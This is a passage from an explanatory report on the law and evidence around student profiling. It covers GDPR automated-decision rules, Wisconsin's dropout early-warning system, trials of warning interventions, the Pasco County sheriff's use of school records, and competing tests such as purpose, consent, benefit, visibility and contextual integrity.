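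These duties apply whatever the system's tier under the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission's guidelines on the bans, AI that the Act does not ban can still be unlawful, for example because it lacks a legal basis.

### When an estimate becomes a decision

Article 22 restricts only significant decisions that software makes alone. In the Working Party's loan examples, it does not apply when a person decides after looking at an automated profile, but it does when an algorithm decides and sends out the answer with no meaningful assessment by a person. The Working Party counts decisions on access to education, such as university admissions, among those that can be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

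Software chooses the next exercise without human involvement, but each choice is trivial. The combined effect of a year of such choices is harder to dismiss. If a program keeps a student on easy material until June, she may never meet the topics that the harder exam requires, and the Working Party treats a prolonged effect as one sign of significance. A rule about individual decisions is an awkward fit for this outcome, because no single choice would have caused it.

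The GDPR gives children some extra protection from automated decisions. Recital 71, part of the preamble that explains the articles, says that such decisions should not concern a child. Article 22 itself has no such rule, and recitals aren't binding on their own, so the Working Party sees no absolute ban. It still recommends that organisations do not, as a rule, use the article's exceptions to justify such decisions about children, though it allows for cases such as protecting a child's welfare.

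The Court of Justice widened Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA, citing trade secrecy, would not tell her how it weighed her data. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the party receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

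The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person complains.

A placement score raises the same question. A testing company might examine 120 eleven-year-olds in September, score each from 0 to 100 and send the scores to their new school, which divides the students into three mathematics groups. In one version, the head teacher copies the company's cut-offs into the timetable. In another, teachers decide the groups after reading each score alongside last year's work and talking to the students, and they move some students up or down. *SCHUFA* concerned contracts, but its reasoning carries over to the first version, where the company's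 score decides the group and nobody at the school could explain it.

The effect on the learner must still be shown to be significant. Placement in a group that the school reshuffles every half-term probably falls short, but a score that sends a child to a vocational rather than an academic school would easily meet the test.

The company's legal role also matters. SCHUFA was a controller, whereas a software supplier that calculates scores on a school's instructions is usually only a processor. The school is then responsible for both the scoring and the decision, and would itself be in breach if it let the software decide without a legal exception. The ruling therefore adds most where an independent testing body sells scores to many schools.

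The Working Party asks for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and doesn't count a token gesture, so a teacher's signature at the end of the process is not enough by itself. How often teachers follow the score is also weak evidence by itself of whether they exercise oversight, since they may agree with it because it is right. Whether they had other information about the student and time to read it is better evidence.

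### What an explanation has to contain

When Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit too weak. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

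A company can't refuse to disclose information by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see.

An explanation of a placement score might tell the student that she got 4 of the 12 fraction questions right, that fractions counted for a third of the score, and that 7 right answers would have put her in the middle group. The formulas of Bayesian knowledge tracing would not help her, but a program built on them could easily work out this explanation. A program built on a neural network could do the same by rerunning the network with some of her answers changed. If the network mostly tracks general ability, as Ding and Larson found, an accurate explanation could be that two more correct answers in geometry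 would have raised her fractions estimate. That might be embarrassing for a school to tell her, and would give it a good reason to buy a different product.

### When an inference becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, unless one of a list of conditions applies. Recital 35 includes disability under health. An organisation can come under this prohibition by inferring such data, even if it collects nothing sensitive. The Working Party points out that food shopping records combined with data on nutrition may show someone's state of health. It also cites a study that used Facebook likes and a little survey information to predict whether a male user was gay, and was right 88 percent of the time.

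A reading tutor logs how long a child spends on each line, which letters she swaps and how often she replays the audio. Using those logs to pick a shorter text is ordinary adaptation. If the program then records "probable dyslexia", it has created health data, and its operator needs a condition under Article 9 of the GDPR on top of its usual lawful basis. A private company will generally need explicit consent before the program makes the inference. A school may be able to rely on a national law on special educational needs. The Working Party adds that the organisation must tell the person about the processing and check that it is compatible with the original purpose.

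The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The prohibition therefore covers a dyslexia label that is mistaken or that the developer never planned. Taken to its limit, this reasoning could also cover raw reading times from which a specialist might detect dyslexia, and the Court hasn't said how far it extends. A sensible company would keep the reading times only briefly and never store the label.

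Article 22(4) also lets software make a significant decision alone using special category data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with safeguards. If software automatically moved a child into a slower group because of the probable dyslexia label, the decision would have to meet these conditions as well as fall under an ordinary Article 22 exception. By contrast, parents who tell the program about a diagnosis so that it will show larger type can give explicit consent on the same screen.

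### The proposed amendments

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have written into the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organisation that lacks realistic means of identifying the person. It would also have rewritten Article 22, and EDRi (2026) objected that the new version moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states have resisted most of this. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It does include a smaller change, which would let a company rely on the contract exception for an automated decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to use the least intrusive.

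On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the Council also wants to let companies train AI on personal data in their legitimate interest, with a right to object. That could cover training an AI tutor on students' logs, although the May text says that the person's own interests, particularly a child's, can outweigh the company's.

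Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can't start until it does. The current articles and the Court's rulings apply until those negotiations finish. The Council's version would change little for most schools, even if it became law. Its contract exception might help a private language school that wants to use an algorithm to place applicants, but a state school usually has no contract with its pupils.

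## Predicting which students will fail

The GDPR's definition of profiling covers both a forecast that a student will drop out and an estimate of her skill with fractions, but the evidence behind the two is very different. Every new answer tests the skill estimate, and the program can correct it within minutes. Nobody can check a forecast made when she is 13 until she is 18, which is too late for a correction to help her. A forecasting model therefore bases its prediction on how many earlier students who were like her at the same age finished school.

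Schools use background facts to predict failure because they have them before the first lesson, when there are no answers or logins to analyse. A school's records may already show a student's sex, family income, ethnic origin and previous school. These facts predict results, but the student can't change any of them. If she learns to add fractions, her 40 percent score on fractions will go up, while a forecast that depends on her family's income will barely move, however hard she works.

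*A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) compares 14 models on records of online study and finds that, once a student has started a course, early engagement predicts dropout better than background does. A university could produce usable scores by week four. The best model that used only the first weeks of data had a concordance of 0.674, meaning that it correctly picked which of two students would leave sooner about two times in three. A university that can wait a month therefore has little need for facts about a student's family, but the choice is harder for a school system that wants a warning four years ahead.

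### How an early-warning system is built

By 2015 about half of American public schools had some form of early-warning system, and they are still spreading. Malaysia launched a national one in 2025 to cover 5 million students, according to UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* (2026). Researchers have studied few early-warning systems as closely as the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran from 2012 to 2023. The department gave its data and models to Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), who describe both in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

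The designers first choose an outcome to predict. DEWS predicted whether a student would graduate from high school within four years, so a student who took five years counted the same as one who never finished. The designers then choose the features, the facts the model may use. DEWS had more than 40, including race, sex, family income, test scores, absences and disciplinary record, along with facts about the school, such as its size and the share of students who weren't White.

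The model's training cohort is the group of earlier students it learns from. For eighth-graders (about 13 years old) in 2020–21, the cohort was students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so each child's prediction was based on what had happened to children five to nine years ahead of her. According to *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), small districts often have too few past students for this and need to borrow records from elsewhere. A school can also avoid machine learning and issue a warning whenever a student's average grade falls below a fixed level.

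DEWS gave each student a probability of graduating on time, with a margin of about three points either way for most students. It labelled a student "high risk" if the whole range was below 78.5 percent and "low risk" if the whole range was above it. The department chose that threshold early in the programme to get a suitable number of students into each category, so the label partly reflected how many students schools could attend to.

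| Predicted chance of graduating on time | Label | Share of students | Share who did graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 75.5% | High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
| About 75.5% to 81.5% | Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Above about 81.5% | Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The last part of these systems is the message to staff or students. DEWS put its scores on a website for school staff, and counsellors used them to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. Other systems contact the student directly by email, text, phone or app notification.

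### How accurate the warnings are

DEWS was good at ranking students. Perdomo and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.80, which means that in about four out of five pairs of one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the one who graduated on time had the better score. But most students labeled high-risk graduated on time. Among 1,000 eighth-graders, about 110 would get that label, and roughly 33 of them would not graduate on time. About 25 of the 830 students labeled low-risk would also not graduate on time, and they would get no warning.

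The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, collected students' reactions to DEWS in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), which repeats the conclusion of the site's earlier investigation that the algorithms "don't work". Perdomo and colleagues conclude that DEWS sorted students accurately. The two conclusions are about different questions. A counsellor with time for one student in nine does much better with the list, because three in ten students on it won't graduate on time, compared with one in ten across the state. But a teacher who hears that a particular boy on the list is a likely dropout has probably been told something false, since seven in ten students on it will graduate on time.

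Some false alarms may be students who graduated because they were flagged and got help. This can't explain many of the false alarms in Wisconsin, because the highest plausible estimate of the label's effect on graduation is about 12 percentage points.

### How the errors fall on different groups

The Markup's April 2023 investigation drew on an internal analysis in which the department had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern. DEWS underestimated everyone's chance of graduating, but it underestimated White students' chances more. Among students who actually had an 80 percent chance, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.60. A counsellor working up from the lowest score would have reached the White students first, although these two groups were equally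 likely to drop out.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that 94 percent of 1,000 White students and 75 percent of 1,000 Black students graduate on time, which are roughly Wisconsin's rates. Suppose also that the label is equally reliable for both groups, so that 60 percent of flagged students graduate on time anyway. If the system flags 60 White students, it wrongly flags 36 of the 940 who graduate on time, or 4 percent. If it flags 400 Black students, it wrongly flags 240 of the 750 who graduate on time, or 32 percent. As long as graduation rates differ, an imperfect model can't make the label equally reliable for both groups and also have the same error rates for both.

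Which inequality is worse depends on what happens to students labelled as likely to fail. If they get a tutor and a counsellor's time, the ranking by score was unfair to non-White students, but the false alarms were unfair to Black students if the label lowers expectations of them.

Leaving race out of the model would probably have changed little in Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues found that among students in the same school environment, race, sex and test scores were only weakly related to graduation. The state's districts are so segregated by income that the school accounts for most of the difference in graduation.

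### Whether acting on a warning helps

Purdue University built Course Signals to warn students in large introductory courses while they could still recover. It combined each student's marks, activity in the online course system and background into a red, yellow or green light, and lecturers then sent messages suggesting where to get help. In 2012 Purdue staff reported in EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine about technology in universities, that 87 percent of students who had taken at least one Signals course were retained after four years, against 69 percent of those who had taken none.

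Mike Caulfield, an educational technologist, suspected that staying enrolled led students to take Signals courses, rather than the reverse. Students who leave early take fewer courses, so they are less likely to take one that uses Signals. If 2 percent of all courses used the software and it had no effect, a student who left after five courses would have a 10 percent chance of having taken a Signals course, and one who stayed for 40 courses would have a 55 percent chance. Alfred Essa, then head of research at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, tested the idea with a simulation in which students received a piece of chocolate instead of a Signals course. According to Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope*, Essa concluded that chocolate doesn't improve retention either, although the simulated data made it look as if it did.

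Matthew Pistilli of Purdue defended the figures as "a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and said that more research was needed. But a simple comparison of retention rates can't separate the two explanations. In *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013), a summary of the dispute, Caulfield expects some retention benefit to survive a corrected analysis, though well below the 21 percent Purdue had claimed.

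The error doesn't affect Purdue's figures on grades. In a statistics course, the share of students with a D or an F fell from 31 to 14 percent compared with an earlier class under the same professor, and in a much larger psychology course it fell from 19 to 14 percent. But an earlier class is a weak comparison, because Purdue students were also doing better without the software. Caulfield had noted in a post on the blog Hapgood, *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012), that two-year retention among students who never took a Signals course rose from 73 percent for the 2007 cohort to 82 percent for the 2009 cohort.

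The Open University, a British distance-learning university, has better evidence. Its main system, OU Analyse, bases its predictions on demographic data and daily records of online activity, and includes reasons for each one. Each week, tutors see an estimate of each student's risk of failing or not submitting the next assignment (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2019, *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics*). By 2020 the system was available to tutors on every undergraduate module.

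The university tested outreach using a second model, which predicts whether a student will reach the next milestone and complete the course. *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 630 students with a low predicted chance of completing, in which support staff texted, phoned and emailed 318 chosen at random. Significantly more of the contacted students stayed than of the rest. The trial shows that contacting such students helps, but since everyone in it had a low score, it doesn't show that the model chose them better than a tutor would have.

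Wisconsin never ran a trial, but its threshold for the high-risk label allows a similar comparison, because students at 75.4 percent and 75.6 percent are nearly identical and only the first gets the label. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of a threshold in districts that used the website. They estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 12), and that the moderate label raised it by about 2 points compared with the low-risk label (−3 to 7). Both estimates are encouraging, but both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

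One likely reason for the weak result is that the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction did not prescribe what schools should do for flagged students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes this gap and adds that the department kept no systematic record of what schools did. The department withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it reconsidered its tools, according to its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. Wisconsin later reported a record on-time graduation rate of 92 percent for 2024–25, but that is little evidence of the withdrawal's effect, because most of those students had been in eighth grade when DEWS was still running.

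### Trials of the warning and trials of the help

The cleanest test of the score itself was at a large Dutch university, where researchers randomised whether counsellors received information about their students' risk. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* reports that the predictions were accurate, but counselling with them did not reduce dropout or poor results. Sending predictions to students did no better in a Canadian statistics course, where Sanusi, Collier and Rotondi emailed a predicted final grade to 178 of 358 students. Those students averaged 73.5 percent and the others 72.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

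TASO, a British centre that evaluates ways of helping students succeed at university, published two more trials in March 2026. *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026) tested an app notification with links to support, sent to first-year students whose attendance fell below 60 percent. In the second week afterwards, attendance was 33.7 percent in the group eligible for notifications and 32.9 percent in the control group. Data errors meant that some students missed a notification they should have had, so the true effect may be a little larger. *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of East Anglia)* (2026) compared a 100-word email with a 700-word one. The short version raised the share of students who filled in the attached form by 21 percentage points, but had no significant effect on attendance. Students had missed classes because of illness, money problems,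 long journeys and family duties, which an email doesn't resolve.

High schools have had slightly better results. In a trial with 73 American schools, those that adopted an early-warning system had less chronic absence and fewer course failures after a year (THE Journal, *Study*, 2017). Perdomo and colleagues add that suspensions and the share of students with low grade averages did not change, and that a second trial in 41 schools had similar results.

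The largest test of warnings combined with intensive help is MAAPS, a trial across 11 American universities with about 10,000 students from low-income families or whose parents had no degree. Half of them got an extra adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students, reviewed their plans and received automated alerts. After six years, 70 percent of each group had graduated, according to Ithaka S+R's independent evaluation, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*. At Georgia State University, which designed the programme and was the only university to keep it going for all six years, the graduation rate was 7 points higher in the advised group and 15 points higher among Black students. At the University of California, Riverside, the advised group was 5 points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. With 11 universities, some differences in both directions will arise by chance, so both results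 need some caution.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines records of 5,269 meetings held by Georgia State's advisers to find the source of that gain. It tests whether the advisers' choices were related to students' later results in ways that the university's data about each student could not explain. It estimates that two in three interventions plausibly drew on knowledge missing from that data, and the advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. A university that buys the alerts without hiring the advisers has little reason to expect the same gain.

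Help alone doesn't guarantee success either. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) tested an established support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban school districts and found a small, statistically insignificant effect on graduation. Some studies without random assignment report better results, including two cited in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), one on coaching guided by predictions in community colleges and one on an early-alert programme. But such comparisons can greatly exaggerate benefits, as Course Signals showed.

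### Warning, silence and the label

Defenders of early warning argue that doing nothing harms students. About 6,000 students a year drop out of Wisconsin's public schools, most of them in the last two years of school, but the signs usually appear in the middle grades, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. A school that waits until a 17-year-old stops coming has missed the years when help was easiest to give. The Open University trial supports this argument most directly, because the university could identify the students in its control group as struggling but did not contact them, and fewer of them stayed than in the group it contacted. Students may also welcome a warning. In an earlier pair of British trials, TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions*, adding a phone call to an email made no measurable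 difference to engagement, but students liked the call because it felt as if "the university cared".

Critics reply that warning about a student also means judging them. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a history of stigmatising the "dropout". One student who spoke to The Markup was surprised that an algorithm used race to predict young people's futures. The student thought the state should use the information to improve places like the north side of Milwaukee instead of labelling children.

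The best-known evidence that labels change pupils' results is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). The psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. The youngest of those pupils gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates. Later replications had mixed results. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils, but that the effects are usually small and possibly stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups, whom a system like DEWS flags most often.

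Perdomo and colleagues' comparison at the threshold also captures any discouragement, because it measures the label's net effect. If the high-risk label had done serious damage, students just below the threshold would have graduated less often than those just above it. The interval allows for a loss of about 2 points at most. That is reassuring about graduation, but the comparison can't show whether teachers' help made up for lower expectations, or how students felt about being on the list.

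### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues propose a way to direct help without labelling any child. They trained one model on all of Wisconsin's data on its eighth-graders and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They used each model to pick the 11 percent of students at greatest risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61 percent in the first group and 68 percent in the second. If help raises a student's chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, both groups have enough room to improve that helping either would produce about the same number of extra graduates. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

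Ranking schools by facts like these requires no evaluation of any individual, so it avoids the GDPR's definition of profiling. It can also direct help to whole schools, such as smaller classes or better buildings, which a list of students' names can't do. But it depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to a place like New York City without further research. It also misses struggling students in successful schools. In their test data, about one in ten students fell outside the school-based ranking's high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating on time.

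## Tests proposed for separating support from profiling

A tutor or adviser has to know something about a student to help her, so ranking schools is no use to them. The GDPR's definition of profiling doesn't separate the models people welcome from the ones they fear. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed five other tests for doing so, based on what the model is for, whether the student agreed to it, whether it helps her, whether she can see it, and whether her data stay with the people she would expect to have them.

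Three cases show how these tests differ. In the first, a program picks a student's next exercise based on an estimate of her skill. In the second, a university sends a student's risk score to an adviser. In the third, the police obtain a school's records, as happened in Pasco County, Florida.

### School records in a sheriff's office

Pasco's school district had an early-warning system that tracked every student's grades, attendance and behaviour, and sheriff's deputies who worked in its schools had access to it. Bedi and McGrory (2020) reported in *Pasco’s sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals* that the sheriff's office combined this data with state child-welfare files and its own police records to score children in 16 categories. One D, three absences in a quarter, or a parent going to prison was enough for an "at risk" label in a category.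 The office kept a list of 420 children who, by the reasoning of its manual, were likely to become criminals. It told neither the children nor their parents, and the schools superintendent said he hadn't known that the office used school data this way.

The sheriff's office said the list only helped deputies offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and free clothes. But the manual encouraged deputies to use their relationships with students to find "the seeds of criminal activity". David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, told the reporters that the method would include a large number of children, the vast majority of whom would never get into serious trouble.

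In May 2021 the sheriff revised his agreement with the school board. He told the Associated Press (2021) that his deputies had never used grades, attendance or discipline to mark a child as a future criminal, which seems to conflict with the manual. Critics wrote in the Tampa Bay Times' *‘Predictive policing’ continues in Pasco’s school; it’s been amended, not ended* that the new agreement still gave the sheriff's office access to school records. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement from the law firm that sued the sheriff, reports that he admitted in December 2024 that his office had violated the Constitution. That case concerned a separate list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, whose homes deputies visited repeatedly. Southern Legal Counsel, which won a court ruling that the office had unlawfully withheld records, describes the wider programme as discontinued.

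### Purpose

Under a purpose test, modelling a student is acceptable as long as it serves her education. Legislators have favoured this test, and the best-known version is the California Legislature's *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act* (2014), or SOPIPA. It bars companies that run websites and apps for schools from using the information they gather "to amass a profile about a pupil", "except in furtherance of K–12 school purposes" (kindergarten to the end of high school). Counsel Stack's *§ 22584*, a copy of the law before this year's amendment, has a separate clause that lets companies use pupils' data "for adaptive learning or customized pupil learning purposes".

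The skill estimate passes easily because a specific clause covers it. The risk score passes too, because school purposes include anything that helps to administer school activities. But California bars the mathematics company from advertising private tuition to a student's parents in the week her estimate falls, because companies may market educational products to parents only if the marketing doesn't result from data they obtained through the school service.

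SOPIPA is much weaker on police access. It does not limit police authority to obtain data from a company as the law allows or a court orders. It also binds companies, not schools, so a California school district could give deputies access, as the Pasco district did, without breaking SOPIPA.

California tightened the rule on 10 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed *AB 1159* (California Legislature, 2026) over the opposition of the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce (Echelman, 2026, *Tech companies are selling kids' data*). From next year, a profile must serve school purposes and also be for the use and benefit of both the school and "the teacher, pupil, or parent". Companies may not collect information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity or reproductive health for any purpose. Similar rules will protect college students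 from July 2027.

The amendment also forbids companies to use identifiable student data to train generative AI or develop an AI system, though another clause lets them use data to develop and improve their own service. A company that fits the four parameters of Bayesian knowledge tracing to last year's logs could fall under either clause. It can avoid the problem by first removing students' identities and letting the school review how it did so.

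A rule based on purpose needs someone to check the purpose. *Privacy for every student*, a campaign page by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the bill, reports one enforcement action under the existing law in nearly a decade. Under the amendment, students who suffer actual harm can sue for at least $500 per violation.

Section 9 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which DPDP Wiki reproduces, forbids "tracking or behavioural monitoring of children" and advertising targeted at them, from 13 May 2027. The Act defines a child as anyone under 18. CUTS, an Indian think tank, warned that a complete ban on monitoring could harm adaptive learning platforms. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) then lifted both the ban and the parental consent requirement for certain institutions. According to DPDP Wiki's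 *Fourth Schedule*, schools may track and monitor children for their educational activities or "in the interests of safety of children enrolled".

A school in Delhi can therefore use skill estimates and risk scores. A company that sells the same mathematics program directly to families may not count as an educational institution, and would then need another exemption. The safety exception is worryingly broad, because Pasco's sheriff also said that sharing school data kept campuses safe. The Act's separate ban on processing likely to harm a child's well-being still applies.

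The UK's Children's Code sets standards for online services that children are likely to use. Its chapter *Profiling*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, requires services to switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to keep it on. A service doesn't need to offer a switch for profiling that is essential to what the child asked for, but the ICO reads "essential" narrowly. It rejects "providing a personalised service" as too vague a purpose and wants a separate setting for each type of profiling.

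The provider of an adaptive tutor that a child uses at home could fairly claim that the tutor can't work without skill estimates. If the tutor also predicted whether she would drop out, or noted when she sounded discouraged, the provider would have to justify each feature as essential or let her turn it off. The code suits skill estimates better than California's broad "school purposes" standard does, because it applies to individual features of a product. But it has little bearing on how a school itself deals with advisers or the police.

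The EU's Digital Services Act contains the narrowest of these rules. Under Article 28(2), which EdLaw reproduces, online platforms may not show users advertisements based on profiling with their personal data when the platforms are reasonably certain that those users are minors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) confirm that "profiling" has the same meaning here as in the GDPR. The ban is simple to apply because it makes no exception for consent or for educational products. But it doesn't cover any of the three cases, and it wouldn't prohibit the tuition advertisement, because the parents who see it are adults.

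### Consent

Abelardo Pardo and George Siemens, in *Ethical and privacy principles for learning analytics* (2014), proposed the principles of transparency, student control over data, security, and accountability. Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo, in *Learning Analytics* (2013), had argued that universities should treat students as agents who collaborate in the work and give informed consent to the collection and use of their data. They also wanted data to have an agreed expiry date, because a student's identity and performance change. A skill estimate almost meets that condition automatically, because each new answer replaces the last estimate, but a risk score calculated when a student is 13 may stay on file for years.

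The usual objection to relying on consent is that students can't freely refuse their university. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a student whose course requires a particular platform can't refuse its data practices without dropping the course. Slade and Prinsloo held that higher education has to use data, so they never treated consent as the only condition.

Consent works unevenly across the three cases. For the skill estimate, a student has a real choice only if the school also offers the same exercises in a fixed order. A university can more easily let a student refuse a risk score, because it can leave her off the adviser's list and she can still book an appointment. But the students who refuse may be the ones who need an adviser most. In Pasco, requiring parents' permission first would probably have kept most children off the list, since few parents would agree to let deputies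 check their child's report card for signs of crime.

A purpose rule can also override consent. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families and schools on technology, explains that under SOPIPA, a California law, companies can't build marketing profiles of students even with consent. This approach makes more sense for children, who would otherwise face a consent box in every app their teacher assigns. For adults at university, a choice about optional uses still has some value if they lose nothing by refusing.

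### Benefit

In *An elephant in the learning analytics room* (2017), Prinsloo and Slade argue that universities have a moral and legal obligation to act on what their data show about students. They base this on the university's duty to teach effectively and its fiduciary duty, which is to look after students' interests because it holds power over them. They say the obligation includes funding, because a warning does little without staff to follow it up. They also acknowledge that budgets limit what universities can do and that many at-risk students don't respond to offers of help.

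Under this test, a risk score may pass if it goes to an adviser with 150 students and time to meet them, but the same score probably fails if the adviser has 1,500 students. Trials of early-warning systems support this distinction, since predictions alone rarely helped. A university should therefore work out how many students it can help before it decides how many to score.

The skill estimate passes with a modest benefit, and a wrong estimate does the student little harm. The Pasco list fails because the sheriff offered no evidence that it helped the children on it. But he claimed a benefit, and the test would have given parents no way to challenge that claim before anyone measured the benefit.

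Alan Rubel and Kyle Jones, in *Student privacy in learning analytics* (2016), argue that results alone can't justify learning analytics. They question whether it improves learning, but argue that even large benefits wouldn't cancel a student's interest in deciding how others collect information about her. They also doubt that better grades are the only good that justifies higher education, which is supposed to produce people who can run their own lives. An adult who declines help and then fails a course has made her own choice, and a university that monitored her closely enough to prevent the failure may have taken away some of her freedom to make it. This argument is much weaker for a nine-year-old.

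### Visibility

Researchers on tutoring systems have approached the problem by letting students see the model a system builds of them. Susan Bull and Judy Kay, who developed a framework for describing these open learner models, write that this can make the model more accurate, help students reflect on and plan their work, and respect their right to see what a system holds about them. Some systems only let students view the model, while others also let them edit it or dispute an estimate with the program.

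Bull and Helen Pain built a system of the last kind in the 1990s, called Mr Collins, which taught pronoun placement in Portuguese. For each rule, it stored its confidence in the student's knowledge and the student's own confidence. If the two differed, the student could ask to see the system's evidence, and the system could give her a test question to settle the disagreement. This is better than letting students edit their scores directly, because a student who raised her own score to 0.95 could then skip practice she needs.

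*Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model* (2017), by Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven, reports two classroom experiments with 302 pupils learning to solve equations. In the smaller one, pupils who could see and assess their skills learned more. In the larger one, the open model helped only when pupils had some say in which problems they did next. That makes sense, because a pupil who sees that she is weak at fractions gains little if she can't choose to practise them.

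Learning analytics dashboards, which show students charts of their activity and progress, have done worse. Rogers Kaliisa and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (2024) and found little support for the claim that dashboards raise achievement. But the right to see a record doesn't depend on higher marks, because a student can catch errors in her record even if seeing it doesn't help her learn.

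A skill estimate is easy to show to a student, and she can easily dispute it by answering three more questions. A forecast is much harder to dispute, because she can point out a wrong absence in her record but can't yet show that the forecast is wrong. Seeing it may also discourage her. An adviser could instead show her the facts behind it, such as four missed assignments, which she can check and act on.

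Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program* cites a principle from 1973 that no system of records about people should be secret. Pasco's list fails this test outright. In an open letter, the PASCO Coalition (2021), a group campaigning against the programme, demanded that the authorities notify every family in writing and give them what they needed to challenge a child's "risk scores". Notifying families would have allowed them to complain years earlier. But telling parents that deputies considered their son a likely criminal wouldn't have made the list acceptable, and the coalition also wanted the authorities to erase it.

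### Context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004 and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why the same record can be harmless in one office and harmful in another. It holds that every setting has norms about how information should flow, and that breaking them violates privacy even if the information is accurate and nobody stole it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

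Nissenbaum describes each flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. For example, a school sends a student's absences to her adviser on the understanding that the adviser will use them to help her. If a deputy receives them and can use them in an investigation, the student, the sender and the information are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who spoke to Bedi and McGrory, similarly said that sensitive information about children should stay "in the hands of people who can offer help".

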